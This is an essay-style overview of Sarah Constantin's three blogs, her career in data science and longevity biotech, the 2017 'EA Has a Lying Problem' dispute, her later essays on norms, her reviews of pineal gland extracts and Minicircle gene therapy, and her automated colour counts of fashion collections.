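# Sarah Constantin's Blogging, from Otium to Rough Diamonds

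## Constantin's career and the sequence of blogs

Sarah Constantin is a science and technology writer who trained as a mathematician and has worked in data science, machine learning and biotech. Constantin has blogged on three sites. Otium, on the blogging service WordPress, is named after the Latin word for leisure given to study. The second blog is on the code-hosting service GitHub. The third, Rough Diamonds, is a Substack newsletter that was still running in autumn 2026. The posts include essays on how to reason, reviews of medical research, arguments about AI and counts of the colours in fashion collections.

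Much of the discussion of these posts has taken place in two overlapping communities, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community is a network of writers and readers who try to improve their reasoning and discuss the risks of advanced AI. Its group blog and forum is LessWrong, where Constantin's posts also appear. Members of the EA movement use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

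### From mathematics to biotech

Constantin lists a bachelor's degree from Princeton (2010) and a doctorate in applied harmonic analysis from Yale (2015) on the GitHub blog's about page. Applied harmonic analysis studies how to break complicated signals or data into simple components, such as waves of different frequencies, and how to use those components in practice. According to *Sarah Constantin, Ph.D*, a short biography on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, the doctoral work focused on manifold learning and applied it to systems biology. Manifold learning is a family of machine-learning methods for finding a few underlying dimensions in data with many measurements.

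The GitHub list then names three technology companies, without dates: Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses; Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses machine learning to look for drugs; and Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks. Constantin did data science at Palantir and worked on video analysis at Starsky. The Recursion job was over by early 2018, because Constantin spoke of it in the past tense in Lifespan.io's interview *Sarah Constantin* (2018). Constantin's work there supported phenotypic screens for treatments of genetic disease. In these screens, researchers try many compounds on living cells and look for a visible improvement, without first choosing a molecule in the body for the drug to act on.

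The occasion for that interview was the Longevity Research Institute (LRI), a nonprofit that Constantin founded and planned to launch in April 2018. It is not the Lifespan Research Institute, which has the same initials. LRI aimed to identify, by 2030, therapies that demonstrably extend healthy human life. Dozens of compounds had lengthened the lives of mammals in at least one experiment, but other laboratories had rarely repeated the work. LRI meant to raise money for repeat studies in mice and rats, register the designs in advance and release all the data. Constantin traced the commitment to open data to a background in data science, where anyone who tests enough hypotheses can find a spurious result. The institute has since closed, after finding that a pineal gland extract did not lengthen the lives of mice.

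About a year into LRI, Constantin wanted to go beyond compounds with a record in mammals and screen large numbers of new ones in a short-lived animal. The first plan was to use the roundworm *C. elegans*, a standard animal in ageing research. As Constantin told Lifespan.io in *Sarah Constantin on the Daphnia of Daphnia Labs*, Leon Peshkin, a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, argued for the water flea Daphnia instead. Roundworms flush out foreign chemicals very well, so a drug may have no effect on them for reasons that have little to do with mammals. Daphnia are sensitive to toxins, live for about a month and are transparent, so a camera can follow them without anyone handling them. Software would track each animal on video and identify movement patterns associated with age. A drug would be promising if it kept the animals alive or active for longer.

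Advisers then pointed out that new compounds could be patented and that the project made more sense as a business, so Constantin incorporated Daphnia Labs as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In late 2019 it had a prototype and some early data, and Constantin hoped to raise seed money in 2020. How the company ended is unclear.

Constantin's next known employer was Nanotronics. Constantin wrote on the Substack about page, reproduced in the directory entry Newsletterly's *Rough Diamonds*, that Nanotronics staff built AI-controlled factories for manufacturers. The job probably fell between 2020 and 2024. The GitHub about page, which Constantin wrote after starting Daphnia Labs, omits Nanotronics, but by about the end of 2024 the biography in another directory entry, Reletter's *Rough Diamonds*, included the words "ex-Nanotronics".

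Constantin stayed involved in biology throughout. The recordings on *Sarah Constantin*, her speaker page at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, include a June 2019 panel on investing in longevity and a September 2020 talk on therapies for the ageing immune system. A July 2025 recording covers how language models (AI systems trained to continue text) can speed up biotech.

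In a footnote to *Some Ways I Think About Evaluating Grant Applications* (2026), Constantin describes being "in the field-building business" but does not name an employer. Constantin uses the term to mean making a new or neglected research area comprehensible and attractive to strong researchers, through money, communication, meetings and institutions. Constantin used to regard this as make-work, but began to reconsider after the success of the Longevity Fund, which the scientist Laura Deming started when there was almost no money for turning ageing research into companies.

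### Dating the three blogs

Otium was running by January 2017. On January 11, Raemon (2017) responded in *Building Cooperative Epistemology* to a recent Constantin essay about honesty in EA, and pointed readers to another of her essays, *A Return to Discussion*, as background to an attempt to revive LessWrong. Constantin evidently already had readers in both the EA and LessWrong communities, so the blog is probably older, but the date of its first post is uncertain.

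Otium was still active two years later. *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), about text generated by the language model GPT-2, appeared there on 25 February 2019. The next day, bjonnh (2019) shared the post's WordPress address in a chat group for users of the programming language Kotlin, outside the rationalist community. It is unclear whether Constantin posted on Otium long after that.

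The GitHub blog has posts dated 2017, which make it appear to overlap with Otium. One of them is *Response to Criticism* (Constantin, 2017), a follow-up to the essay on honesty. It was most likely imported from WordPress, though Constantin does not mention an import. Stray underscores surround many of the emphasised words. Sites on GitHub usually use Markdown, a plain-text format in which a pair of underscores produces italics only if the second one directly follows a letter or punctuation mark. In this post a space often comes before the second underscore, which is a typical error of software that converts web pages into Markdown. Constantin also refers repeatedly to readers' comments on the earlier post, and GitHub's hosting has no comment system of its own.

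The dates on the early GitHub posts show when Constantin wrote them, not when the site opened. The about page is a slightly better guide because it mentions Daphnia Labs, so its current version dates from 2019 at the earliest. That fits a move from WordPress to GitHub around then or later, though neither the first nor the last new post on the site has a firm date.

The opening date of Rough Diamonds is also missing, but it can be roughly estimated. Reletter counted 113 issues at about the end of 2024 and listed the newsletter as weekly. An unbroken weekly run of that length would have begun in autumn 2022. Constantin's actual pace has been uneven, so the true start could easily be some months earlier or later. One 2024 post, in which Constantin promises a return to the "usual weekly schedule", came after about two months of silence. Newsletterly wrongly labels the newsletter "Inactive"; Constantin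 was still publishing in October 2026, when a new set of colour statistics came out.

Constantin's reasons for leaving WordPress and GitHub are not known, and neither about page includes them. On Substack, Constantin lists the GitHub site as "my old blog #1" and Otium as "my old blog #2", the reverse of the order the dates suggest. The list includes no earlier blog.

### How the posts reach readers

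A WordPress blog is a public website with a comment box under each post, and readers can follow it by email or through a feed. In January 2017, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, used the comments to answer Constantin's criticism. The comments supplied much of the material for the follow-up post, in which Constantin reprinted Todd's answer and conceded having put words in Todd's mouth.

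GitHub's hosting is more basic. The author uploads text files, which the service turns into web pages that are the same for every visitor. It doesn't send emails, and an author who wants comments has to attach a separate tool; otherwise, readers have to discuss posts elsewhere. This setup suits archives and writers who are comfortable with programmers' tools.

Substack emails each post to subscribers and publishes it on the web, where readers can comment. Constantin's issues are free, according to Reletter. Constantin published twelve posts in *Rough Diamonds* between 9 April and 16 July 2024, and readers commented far more on norms and AI than on basic biology. *Normativity and Anti-Normativity*, a philosophical essay, had 39 comments when the archive was captured in July, and a post on adapting language models to imitate a writing style had 25. The two parts of an explainer on what happens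 when a neuron fires had one comment between them. Three months is a small sample, however, and the newest posts had been up for only days.

Cross-posting, or publishing the same text on the author's own blog and on a forum, adds a second audience. On LessWrong, an author can paste in the text or have the site take it from the blog's feed. Members vote the copy up or down, which affects how prominently the site displays it. The copy also has its own address and comment thread, so Substack subscribers and LessWrong members can read the same text without ever seeing each other's replies. For example, the LessWrong version of the post on grant applications is the full essay, including footnotes, so nobody there needs to visit the newsletter.

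A link post contains only a link to the original, sometimes with remarks from whoever posted it. Constantin's essay *EA Has a Lying Problem* reached the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, as a link post. One reader praised the remarks that came with the link but downvoted the page so that others would not waste time on the essay. Otium has no downvotes, so a hostile reader there could leave a comment but could not make the post harder to find.

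Constantin has also written for magazines. The Substack about page links to an article on the history of chemotherapy and another on the end of Moore's Law, the long-standing doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Constantin introduces them as work for "real" magazines (the quotation marks are Constantin's). A forthcoming article for Asterisk, a magazine of long essays with many readers in EA, was part of the reason for the newsletter's two-month silence in 2024.

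### Two self-descriptions

The about pages show how Constantin's description of the writing changed. The GitHub page describes the blog as a place to work things out. "I think in writing", Constantin explains there, and calls the blog eclectic, with two recurrent themes: deep dives into the scientific literature and reflections on how to think well. Two short paragraphs cover Constantin's career, with degrees, years and company names. Constantin connects a lifelong fascination with biology to LRI and Daphnia Labs, and presents both as still operating.

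Constantin's description on Substack begins with the career, a list with jokes that takes up most of the space. Constantin adds "boy do I have stories" about Palantir and mentions the failure of the pineal extract in an apology to Soviet-era mad scientists. Constantin now places the work mostly in "the machine-learning/AI part of the tech world". LRI is defunct, and the list does not name Daphnia Labs. Writing comes after the jobs, as something Constantin also likes to do. The newsletter's subtitle refers to underrated opportunities in science, technology and society, and the description no longer includes the second of the old themes, how to think well.

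It remained in the writing, as the busy comment thread on *Normativity and Anti-Normativity* shows. The change is better understood as a change in how Constantin addresses readers. Readers of the GitHub page learn what Constantin is curious about, while new Substack subscribers learn what experience the posts draw on and what they might be useful for.

A third profile, the Roots of Progress Institute's *Sarah Constantin*, goes further, describing her as a "science generalist" who has written for a general audience for many years. The institute runs a fellowship for writers on scientific and technological progress. The profile lists her interests as large speculative ambitions such as longevity and human enhancement, "the stuff on Francis Bacon's wishlist", and sober assessments of how far off they are.

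## Essays on reasoning and community norms

Constantin's essays on reasoning are often about groups: where people should argue, how honest they have to be with one another, and what to do about someone who seems to be in the wrong. She set out her early position in two Otium essays, one on public discussion and one on honesty in effective altruism (EA).

### The case for public argument

In *A Return to Discussion*, Constantin objected to serious conversation moving from blogs and forums to social media. Raemon later summarised two of the problems with this. Conversations on Facebook are scattered, so nobody can find everything people have said on a topic. It is also hard to build on a particular contribution, because nobody can tell whether the others have read it. A long post at a fixed public address helps with both, because later writers can link to it and expect their readers to know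 it.

LessWrong members who discussed the shift disagreed about its cause. One suspected that people were avoiding accountability, since on a blog a stranger might hold them to the exact words of a passing remark. The same member also cited convenience, because discussion tends to move to whatever format takes the least effort. Someone else replied that some members would put up with inconvenience for the sake of good discussion, but still asked how to make LessWrong easier to use. Another member blamed a user who punished people for their opinions by downvoting them from fake accounts. If convenience or abuse was the main cause, better software would do more to bring people back than an essay could.

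### The honesty dispute of January 2017

Constantin published *EA Has a Lying Problem* on 11 January 2017. In it, she quotes people in EA, mostly from forum and Facebook comments, infers the attitude behind their words, and concludes that the movement does not value honesty enough. Ben Hoffman, a close friend of Constantin's, includes many of the same quotations in his reply, *Between honesty and perjury*.

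The first set came from Ben Todd, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours. Alyssa Vance had written a post on the drawbacks of the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities until retirement. Todd replied that answering such points in public might bring little benefit, because it would not directly help growth or fundraising. He also thought critics should show a post to the organisation concerned before publishing it. Constantin paraphrased this as "we don't want to respond to your criticism", along with a request not to make it in public. She added that Coca-Cola also ignores most of its critics, but its chief executive does not shush them.

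Robert Wiblin, a colleague of Todd's, had taken the pledge. According to Vance, Wiblin said he would simply un-take it if giving 10% no longer seemed the best choice. Wiblin compared the pledge to marriage, which people leave when it becomes too harmful, and speculated that people on the autism spectrum see promises as more binding than others do. Constantin concluded that he did not consider the pledge morally binding and was treating a concern for promises as a medical symptom.

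The next case was Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE). On its leafleting page, ACE ranked the evidence among the strongest for any method of animal advocacy, although there was no experimental evidence that leafleting worked and some evidence that it did not. Jacy Reese, defending the cost-effectiveness estimates, had listed his own intuition as part of the evidence. Constantin also brought up Intentional Insights, a group that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had already repudiated over misleading self-promotion, and asked whether it was a single bad actor or a product of the movement's habits.

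Constantin argues, without relying on any quotation, that errors grow like prices in a financial bubble when people exaggerate the merits of whatever they think does the most good and encourage the public to exaggerate further. Eventually a popular bad idea absorbs most of the attention and money. If people criticise one another's guesses instead, bad ideas fail early.

Raemon roughly agreed with the specific points but thought the essay lacked the cooperative spirit Constantin was asking for. Raemon was less strict than Constantin about never bending the truth, and wanted EA to develop shared ways of weighing messy studies and norms of debate that make people more open. Several commenters on the reply had criticisms of EA that they did not expect to publish. One said that a version safe enough to post would be too watered down or take too long to write, but did not think EA was worse than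 average at accepting criticism.

Hoffman, who had worked at an EA organisation, reframed the argument about Todd as a distinction between factual accuracy and the intent to inform. The example was a *New York Times* article reporting that only a third of surveyed economists thought school vouchers would help students. The figure was roughly right, at 36%, but only 19% disagreed, so the article gave readers the wrong impression. Literal accuracy is enough in a courtroom, where an opponent will supply whatever a speaker leaves out, but when there is no opponent, the audience depends on the speaker's effort to inform them.

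Asking critics, but not supporters, to clear their posts in advance weakens the critics' side, and Hoffman called it a tax on criticism. An organisation that asks for this is obliged to be unusually candid with the public about the evidence against it, and can hardly claim to be too busy to reply. This argument is stronger than Constantin's because it doesn't require guessing Todd's motives, which Hoffman took to be sincere.

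William MacAskill, the head of CEA, defended advance notice in the comments on Hoffman's post. He argued that critics who send a draft a couple of days early write more cooperatively and make fewer of the obvious mistakes that give the target an easy reason to dismiss the rest. Hoffman replied that if ACE had received a private warning, it could have corrected its page before Constantin published and looked like an organisation that fixes its own errors, even though it had for years answered critics only in informal places.

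The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who had criticised the leafleting page in 2015, saw some merit on both sides. If Constantin had contacted one person first, she would have avoided misdescribing his position. But the blogger argued that if critics have to check what people meant, people have to mean what they write.

In the harshest reply, a commenter on the EA Forum called Constantin's essay uncharitable and inflammatory, and also hypocritical because Constantin had said in a comment thread that the exaggeration was deliberate. The commenter thought EA did fairly well, and argued that its organisations were more open than they needed to be to secure funding. When they made mistakes, other members challenged them, and they usually admitted the error and changed course. All of Constantin's examples had drawn challenges at the time. That is a fair point about the movement's members, but ACE was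 slow to respond. Critics had complained for more than a year, and ACE added a disclaimer only after Constantin's essay. The commenter also claimed that EA is more honest than almost any other group, but this was a personal impression, much like Constantin's opposite view.

### What Constantin withdrew and what survives

In a response on 16 January, Constantin withdrew the reading of Todd but not the objection to his advice. Constantin argued that bloggers are taking part in a conversation, and that the public record is a good enough source for what people said in it. Critics who had to stay on good terms with EA organisations would, Constantin argued, become biased in the same way as a journalist who depended on good relations with the White House.

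Constantin did not change position on Wiblin. Some readers had pointed out that a person can take promises seriously and still break one in an emergency, as Jewish law permits breaking a commandment to save a life. Constantin replied that the problem arises earlier, when someone decides whether to promise at all, and that anyone who thinks doubts about the future are no reason to hesitate over a lifelong pledge cannot see the pledge as much of a commitment.

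However, Constantin conceded that the title was wrong, writing that "None of the things I quoted were lies". Most were defences of dishonest behaviour, so "dishonesty" would have been the better word. Constantin also apologised for exaggerating for effect, and said that the claim to have done so on purpose had been an emotional outburst.

Constantin then turned to moral theory. Holly Elmore, an EA member, had asked whether it might be better to win over "easy marks", whose donations would save lives, than to persuade fewer people more respectfully. For an act-utilitarian, who judges each action by its consequences, the answer depends on the numbers. Constantin instead claimed to be a "eudaimonistic virtue ethicist", someone who thinks the point of behaving ethically is to have a better life. On this view, dishonesty predictably damages the liar's own life, so the principle of honesty is a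 safer guide than a hunch that a particular lie would help. Constantin also held that respecting other people's consent is required, but giving to charity is optional. Constantin added that utilitarians have their own reason for a strict rule against lying, because being known as trustworthy brings benefits over time.

This explains the quarrel with Elmore but not the one about the pledge. MacAskill thought that a promise gives a person a strong reason to act, though a serious enough change can override it, and Wiblin wrote that he held the same view. Neither was arguing for breaking promises whenever it was useful. In another January post, Hoffman (2017) suggested that many apparent disagreements about dishonesty are really about how much words have meanings, which fits the quarrel over the pledge better than a clash of moral theories does.

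The strongest part of the original essay is the ACE case, which concerns a public page that gave readers a false impression for a long time, whatever anyone at ACE intended. The case about Todd holds up only in Hoffman's narrower version. Constantin was probably wrong about how lightly Wiblin took the pledge, although his reported readiness to un-take it if something better came along still sounds less binding than a promise as MacAskill describes it. There was still a real problem with the pledge. MacAskill conceded that there was more confusion about it than he had realised and promised a clarification, so people had been making the same promise with different ideas of what it required. The complaint about autism is weaker, since Michael Dickens, who is on the spectrum and disagreed with Wiblin about the pledge, commented that the remark had not felt dismissive.

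The conclusion that EA as a whole undervalues honesty remains unproven. Constantin and a few friends had picked the quotations because they seemed unusually bad. She defended this as a legitimate way to raise a suspicion, arguing that racist remarks by a few members of a presidential administration would suggest that the administration had a problem. But an administration is a small group chosen by its leader, and a few remarks are much weaker evidence about a loose movement. Some of the remarks were also hasty. Wiblin wrote his forum comments in a minute or two each, although the forum was supposed to encourage careful argument.

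In a later LessWrong exchange, one member called *EA Has a Lying Problem* an inflection point, after which people paid attention to this kind of criticism. But the member also thought that courting controversy was about as bad as the problem itself. Nathan Young reposted the essay on the EA Forum on 16 August 2022, ranking it among the three or so best criticisms of EA he had read. The repost scored −3, compared with +31 for Raemon's 2017 reply. Young had invited readers to downvote the repost if they thought others should not read it, so its score is a poor measure of agreement.

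The commenter Kaleem objected that Constantin had admitted to dishonesty in writing the essay, and that it was out of date because EA now offered rewards for good criticism. Linch, another commenter, thought critics did not have to be morally perfect but partly agreed that the essay was out of date. Forum users were still linking to the dispute in 2023 and 2024.

### Norms and decisions in Rough Diamonds

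In *Normativity and Anti-Normativity*, written seven years after the dispute, Constantin (2024) took up the more general question of why people resist being told to do the right thing. Constantin defines normativity as the view that good is better than bad, so there is never a reason to leave something worse on purpose. This is almost a tautology, but it is demanding, because a person who follows it can say "I made the wrong choice" but never "I am making the wrong choice". Anti-normativity is the feeling that living this way would be terrible.

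Constantin thinks most objections to normativity attack a caricature of it. For instance, the saying that an eye for an eye leaves the whole world blind assumes that everyone gouges out eyes. In her view, if enforcing the laws consistently would punish nearly everybody, the laws are too strict and should be changed, rather than waived for a few people out of mercy.

In this account, the real obstacle is mistrust. People who have suffered under harsh judges don't expect the next one to consider what they care about. Constantin felt some of this while reading an online argument about whether Pluto is a planet, in which one participant demanded that people either defend the old classification or give it up. Constantin had no attachment to Pluto, but did to plenty of other things that would be hard to defend in debate. Doing one's best differs from doing what one can justify to a sceptical stranger,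 and people who confuse the two will want some part of life to be exempt from judgement.

Constantin's remedy is to consider the reasons behind the suppressed motive. Someone with a phobia of dogs who calls the fear irrational cannot weigh it against anything. Once they admit that dogs sometimes bite, they can decide whether petting one is worth the risk. The same applies to judging other people. To understand fully why an act is wrong, one needs reasons that would matter even to somebody who wanted to do it.

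A commenter doubted that there is always a hidden reason. Someone may watch a film when they ought to be working without believing on any level that this is better. Constantin could answer that enjoying the film is the hidden value, but an answer that works for every case makes the theory hard to test.

The 2017 essay has little of this patience, and in it Constantin moves quickly from what people wrote to what must be wrong with their attitude. In the 2024 essay, Constantin explains that the older posts often grew out of conversations and were sometimes attempts to put another person's view into words. A friend, Hazard, had collected many of them into an "anti-anti-normativity starter pack", and Constantin no longer agreed with everything in it.

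*Contribution*, from three weeks earlier, supplies a standard for judging such writing. Constantin describes a contribution as something that has value to someone, has some goodwill in it, and is clearly "A Thing", distinct from what people do every day anyway. A ceramic bowl easily qualifies, but talk and opinion usually don't unless the writer adds new information, gathers information in one place or proposes something definite. "A harangue is not a contribution", even if it contains some truth. By this test, the honesty essay does moderately well for collecting its examples and badly for its tone. Constantin rates *Contribution* itself very low on "Thingness".

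The essay ends with a defence of technical language. People who are fixing a machine agree on what "working" means and expect to correct one another, so describing a social problem in technical terms can put people in a more constructive mood even when the terms explain nothing. One commenter, who had proved theorems about quantum computing, objected that all their best work had begun as messing around rather than as a Thing, and that they would have been too scared to start otherwise.

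Two essays from 2026 are closer to practical advice. *Don't Dither* is about people, usually younger than Constantin, who ask whether to quit a job, marry or move, but give only reasons in favour. Constantin tells them to go ahead, because someone in real doubt would be looking for information that could point either way, and they are just waiting to feel sure. Constantin admits to having no idea whether the choice will turn out well, and to finding the hesitation tedious to watch. But Constantin has found that young people try too few things, and thinks people can't do much better than follow their own "integrated judgment and desire".

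LessWrong readers objected to *Don't Dither*. One called it "the opposite of the rationalist project", because intuition is only one piece of evidence for reason to weigh. Another suggested that a person who dithers has an argument against the plan but can't put it into words, perhaps because doing so would mean admitting a fear. This is very close to Constantin's own position in *Normativity and Anti-Normativity*, and *Don't Dither* has no good answer to it.

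A third reader cited, in partial support, an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt in which 22,500 undecided people let a coin toss settle a major decision. Quitting a job raised happiness by an estimated 5.2 points out of 10. However, Levitt's subjects were truly unsure what to do, whereas the hesitant people Constantin describes mostly know what they want.

The other 2026 essay is about when it makes sense to act against competitors. It starts from the usual advice that a small startup in a big market should forget about rivals and concentrate on its customers. The contrast between making something useful and fighting somebody also appears in *Contribution*.

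In *Tech for Thinking*, Constantin (2025) returns to the subject of *A Return to Discussion*. She looks to information technology for improvements, arguing that it shapes the world people perceive, as newspapers and broadcasting did in the twentieth century and blogs did later.

Readers no longer need to belong to the community to follow these later essays. The honesty essay made little sense to anyone who didn't care about the Giving What We Can pledge or a quarrel on the EA Forum, while *Contribution* and *Don't Dither* need no such background. *Normativity and Anti-Normativity* is a partial exception, since Constantin introduces its subject as one that had been "floating around my social circles" and takes an early definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped LessWrong. Constantin remains part of the community and opened a LessWrong page for short posts, *sarahconstantin's Shortform*,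 in October 2024. Community members still supply much of the criticism of Constantin's essays, including those that outsiders can follow.

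## Research reviews, data projects and their link to paid work

In a research review, Constantin reads the scientific papers on a question and reports what they support. One such post, on pineal gland extracts, is unusual because Constantin later ran a nonprofit that tested the claim on mice.

### The pineal gland review

The review *do pineal gland extracts promote longevity* (Constantin, 2017) dates from May 2017, in the Otium years, and is on the GitHub blog. It started from an online database of possible life-extending drugs. The top entry was epithalamin, an extract of the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain that makes the sleep hormone melatonin. The database listed a 31% increase in mouse lifespan for epithalamin. The second entry was the same extract under another name, and melatonin itself was listed at 18%.

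Constantin thinks a crude extract is a reasonable thing to try. Doctors treated patients with ground-up thyroid before anyone knew what thyroid hormone did, and with ground-up adrenal gland before anyone understood cortisol. An organ may contain several useful substances, and an extract can work before chemists have identified them. These are reasons to test extracts in general, but they aren't evidence that this one works.

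Constantin then looked up the study behind the melatonin figure. Walter Pierpaoli had given mice melatonin at night, and the males lived 18% longer but the females did not. However, the mice came from strains that are naturally short of melatonin. "Melatonin Madness", a 1995 paper by two critics, had pointed this out and cited an experiment on a melatonin-producing strain in which the treated mice developed more tumours and died sooner. Pierpaoli had also written a book called *The Melatonin Miracle* and sold melatonin online, which made Constantin even more sceptical. Other studies had more favourable results. In one, males of a melatonin-producing strain lived about 20% longer. In another, treated mice got more lung cancer and lymphoma but still outlived the controls by 5%.

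Most of the evidence on epithalamin came from Vladimir Anisimov, a cancer researcher in St Petersburg. Female rats lived 10% longer on a low daily dose and 25% longer on a dose five times as high. Female mice of one strain lived 40% longer, but old rats did not live significantly longer.

Vladimir Khavinson, a frequent collaborator of Anisimov's, also ran a human trial, randomly dividing 94 women aged 66 to 94 at a St Petersburg veterans' home into four groups. Over six years, 81.8% of the untreated women died, compared with 45.8% of those who took epithalamin for two years, 41.7% of those who took an extract of the thymus gland, and 20% of those who took both extracts for six years. Constantin thought the trial was small for measuring deaths from all causes, but felt that "something might be going on here". The groups averaged fewer than 24 women, so a single death moved a group's figure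 by about four percentage points. Hardly any medicine halves deaths among elderly people, which is another reason to want a second trial.

Much of the review is about how the pineal gland might affect ageing. Rats without one have higher blood pressure, handle sugar badly and produce more stress hormone, much as old rats do, and melatonin reverses some of this. Constantin explained this by the seasons. Long winter nights bring more melatonin, and many animals need to save energy in winter and breed in summer, so the hormone might shift the body from growth and reproduction towards survival. Siberian hamsters exposed to short days reach puberty later, eat 16% less and stay fertile for longer. Eating less also lengthens the lives of laboratory animals, so the two effects could share a cause.

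If the gland protects against ageing, removing it should shorten life. Constantin found one study that had measured this, again by Pierpaoli, with confusing results. Removal at three to five months of age shortened life by 20%, removal at 14 months lengthened it by 12.5%, and removal at seven to nine months or at 18 months made no difference. Pierpaoli inferred that the gland promotes ageing at one precise age, but Constantin thought a single study was far too little evidence for that.

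Constantin was hopeful because some "apparently okay" animal studies pointed to longer life. If these held up, the effect would be the largest Constantin had seen from anything except a very restrictive diet or an obviously dangerous drug. The review is strongest where Constantin traces a headline figure to an unsuitable strain of mouse. It is weaker in judging whether the evidence was independent. Constantin distrusted Pierpaoli for selling melatonin, but did not count it as a problem that nearly all the evidence for epithalamin came from two men who worked together.

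### From the review to the mouse study

A year later, Constantin did count it as a problem. Constantin (2018) returned to the subject in *melatonin and pineal extracts*, written for the newly founded Longevity Research Institute (LRI). It mostly lists results, then covers the main researchers, the state of funding and studies worth doing. The first study it suggests is a repeat of the animal work in a laboratory outside Russia.

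The list made the pineal extract epithalamin look promising. *Pineal peptide preparation epithalamin increases the lifespan of fruit flies, mice and rats* (Anisimov, Mylnikov and Khavinson, 1998) reported lifespan gains of 11–31% across the three species. In a second human trial, 70 elderly patients with heart disease were given injections of epithalamin or a placebo every six months. After three years, 22% of the treated patients had died, compared with 44% of those given the placebo. Constantin called the extract "big news if true".

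The later post leaves out some of the doubts from 2017, though. The earlier post described the result in old rats as not significant, while the later one cites the same paper for a 6.2% longer median life without mentioning significance. It also replaces Pierpaoli's confusing results on removing the gland with a plain statement that rats without the gland live shorter lives. These omissions did little harm, since the institute only had to decide what to test, but they made the evidence look more consistent than it was.

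The 2018 review also mixes up two substances, epithalamin and epitalon. Epithalamin is a crude extract of cattle pineal glands, whereas epitalon (or epithalon) is a single peptide of four amino acids, according to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *Epithalamin and Epithalon*. A recent scientific review, *Epitalon and Epithalamin*, does not treat human results with the extract as direct evidence about the peptide. Constantin lists two mouse studies under epithalamin, although their titles refer to epitalon and to synthetic peptides. Those studies had some of the weakest results on the list. One strain of mice lived 5.3% longer, and the other had no increase in average lifespan.

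In *Introducing the Longevity Research Institute* (May 2018), Constantin named epitalon and a modified buckyball, a cage-shaped carbon molecule, as the first two compounds the institute planned to study. Constantin blamed incentives for the lack of earlier tests. A lifespan study in mice takes two to four years, which is too slow for academics who need to publish, and companies can get a drug approved without one because the US regulator does not treat ageing as a disease.

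Readers on LessWrong asked why the institute would not test all 50 or so known compounds at once. The answer in the thread *How, if at all, do you see LRI comparing to SENS Research Foundation?* was that most of the money goes on keeping the mice, so testing 50 compounds would cost about 50 times as much as testing one. One donor estimated a 10–20% chance of proving that something adds at least 15 years to human life. Another reader called those odds "practically stratospheric" and thought far lower ones would still justify a donation.

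In the Lifespan.io interview *Sarah Constantin*, Constantin had said that the institute's studies would be randomised and blinded, and would use genetically mixed mice, because a drug that helps one inbred strain may do nothing for another. According to her Substack biography, which Newsletterly reproduces, the institute "found out that ground-up pineal glands don't make mice live longer". Despite the institute's commitment to open data, neither a paper nor a data set from the pineal study seems to be public. The strain, the dose and the number of mice are therefore unknown, and it is unclear how closely the study followed the plan.

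This makes the null result hard to interpret. The phrase "ground-up" glands suggests the extract, but the launch post named the peptide. A study big enough to detect a 31% gain could easily miss one of 5%. If the mice were genetically mixed, the Russian findings might still be correct for one inbred strain, though that would be of little use to people. The result does count against the large, general effect that had attracted Constantin in 2017, but the report of it is only one line long, and she probably would not have accepted so brief a report from Anisimov.

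### Minicircle and other biology posts

In April 2024, Constantin wrote about another unproven longevity treatment, a gene therapy from Minicircle, a startup that operated on the Honduran island of Roatán. The therapy is supposed to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Fortune (2023) reported that the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson had received it in September 2023 and cited a 30% gain in the lifespan of mice. Minicircle's trial tracked 44 people aged 23 to 89 for three months, which is far too short to detect an effect on human lifespan.

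Constantin published *Minicircle Follistatin Gene Therapy: How Legit Is It?*, subtitled "adventures in mad science", in *Rough Diamonds* on 19 April. Four days later she published *Bad News for Minicircle*, subtitled "when mad science becomes sad science". Her opinion of Minicircle had evidently fallen. Because Substack emails every post, the revision reached the same subscribers as the original, which would not have happened if she had edited the first post.

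Other critics doubted that the treatment did anything at all. The LessWrong post *on minicircle* endorsed an analysis by Max Berry, who had concluded that the therapy was unlikely to be effective. One complaint was that Minicircle used PEI, a polymer that carries DNA into cells, when fatty particles would have done so more efficiently. Another concerned the choice of promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how actively a cell uses a gene. If little DNA gets in, or cells barely use it, patients make no extra follistatin and the mouse results don't apply to them. Nintil's *Links (78)*, a blogger's reading list, described the therapy as "probably not even raising follistatin". It is unclear whether this was the bad news in Constantin's title. This objection is much easier to settle than the pineal question, since a laboratory can measure follistatin in patients' blood without waiting for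 them to age.

Two posts that July were about gene editing. *Superbabies* covered "advances and challenges", and *Multiplex Gene Editing* was about changing several genes at once, which matters for human enhancement because most human traits depend on many genes.

In 2025, Constantin published *Broad-Spectrum Cancer Treatments*, subtitled "A proposal for a research program", on *Rough Diamonds*. She mentions in *SS26 Color Stats* that she had worked in scientific programme management the year before, as a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that helps donors fund research.

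A five-part series on consciousness followed between June and September. It covered perception and attention, then the pulvinar nucleus, a brain structure, then states such as sleep and coma, and finally the sense of self. Constantin introduced it as "a noob reads neuro". She had also written the pineal review as an outsider reading her way into a field, but this time she was trying to make sense of a whole subject rather than find out whether a treatment worked.

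### Counting the colours in fashion collections

Twice a year, Constantin counts the colours in the new designer collections. Unlike the reviews, this "quixotic little hobby" produces original data. She uses *Vogue*'s photographs of the ready-to-wear shows in New York, London, Milan and Paris. The spring/summer 2025 collections had 13,570 photographs, most showing a different outfit.

Constantin originally counted colours by eye and first automated the work for spring/summer 2024. A script sends each photograph to a language model that can interpret images, currently GPT-4o, to identify the colours in the outfit, then tallies the colour names across all the photographs. It matches exact words, so it counts "gray" and "grey" as separate colours.

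Constantin ran every image from the fall/winter 2024 collections through an earlier model, GPT-4 with vision, twice, because language models can give a different answer each time. This took several days and cost $350.88. The model refused to describe about 10–15% of the images. The two color rankings were very similar. Black, white and silver ranked highest both times, and most of the differences further down were between near-synonyms such as "dark red" and "deep red". Constantin decided that the method was consistent and accurate enough to replace counting by hand.

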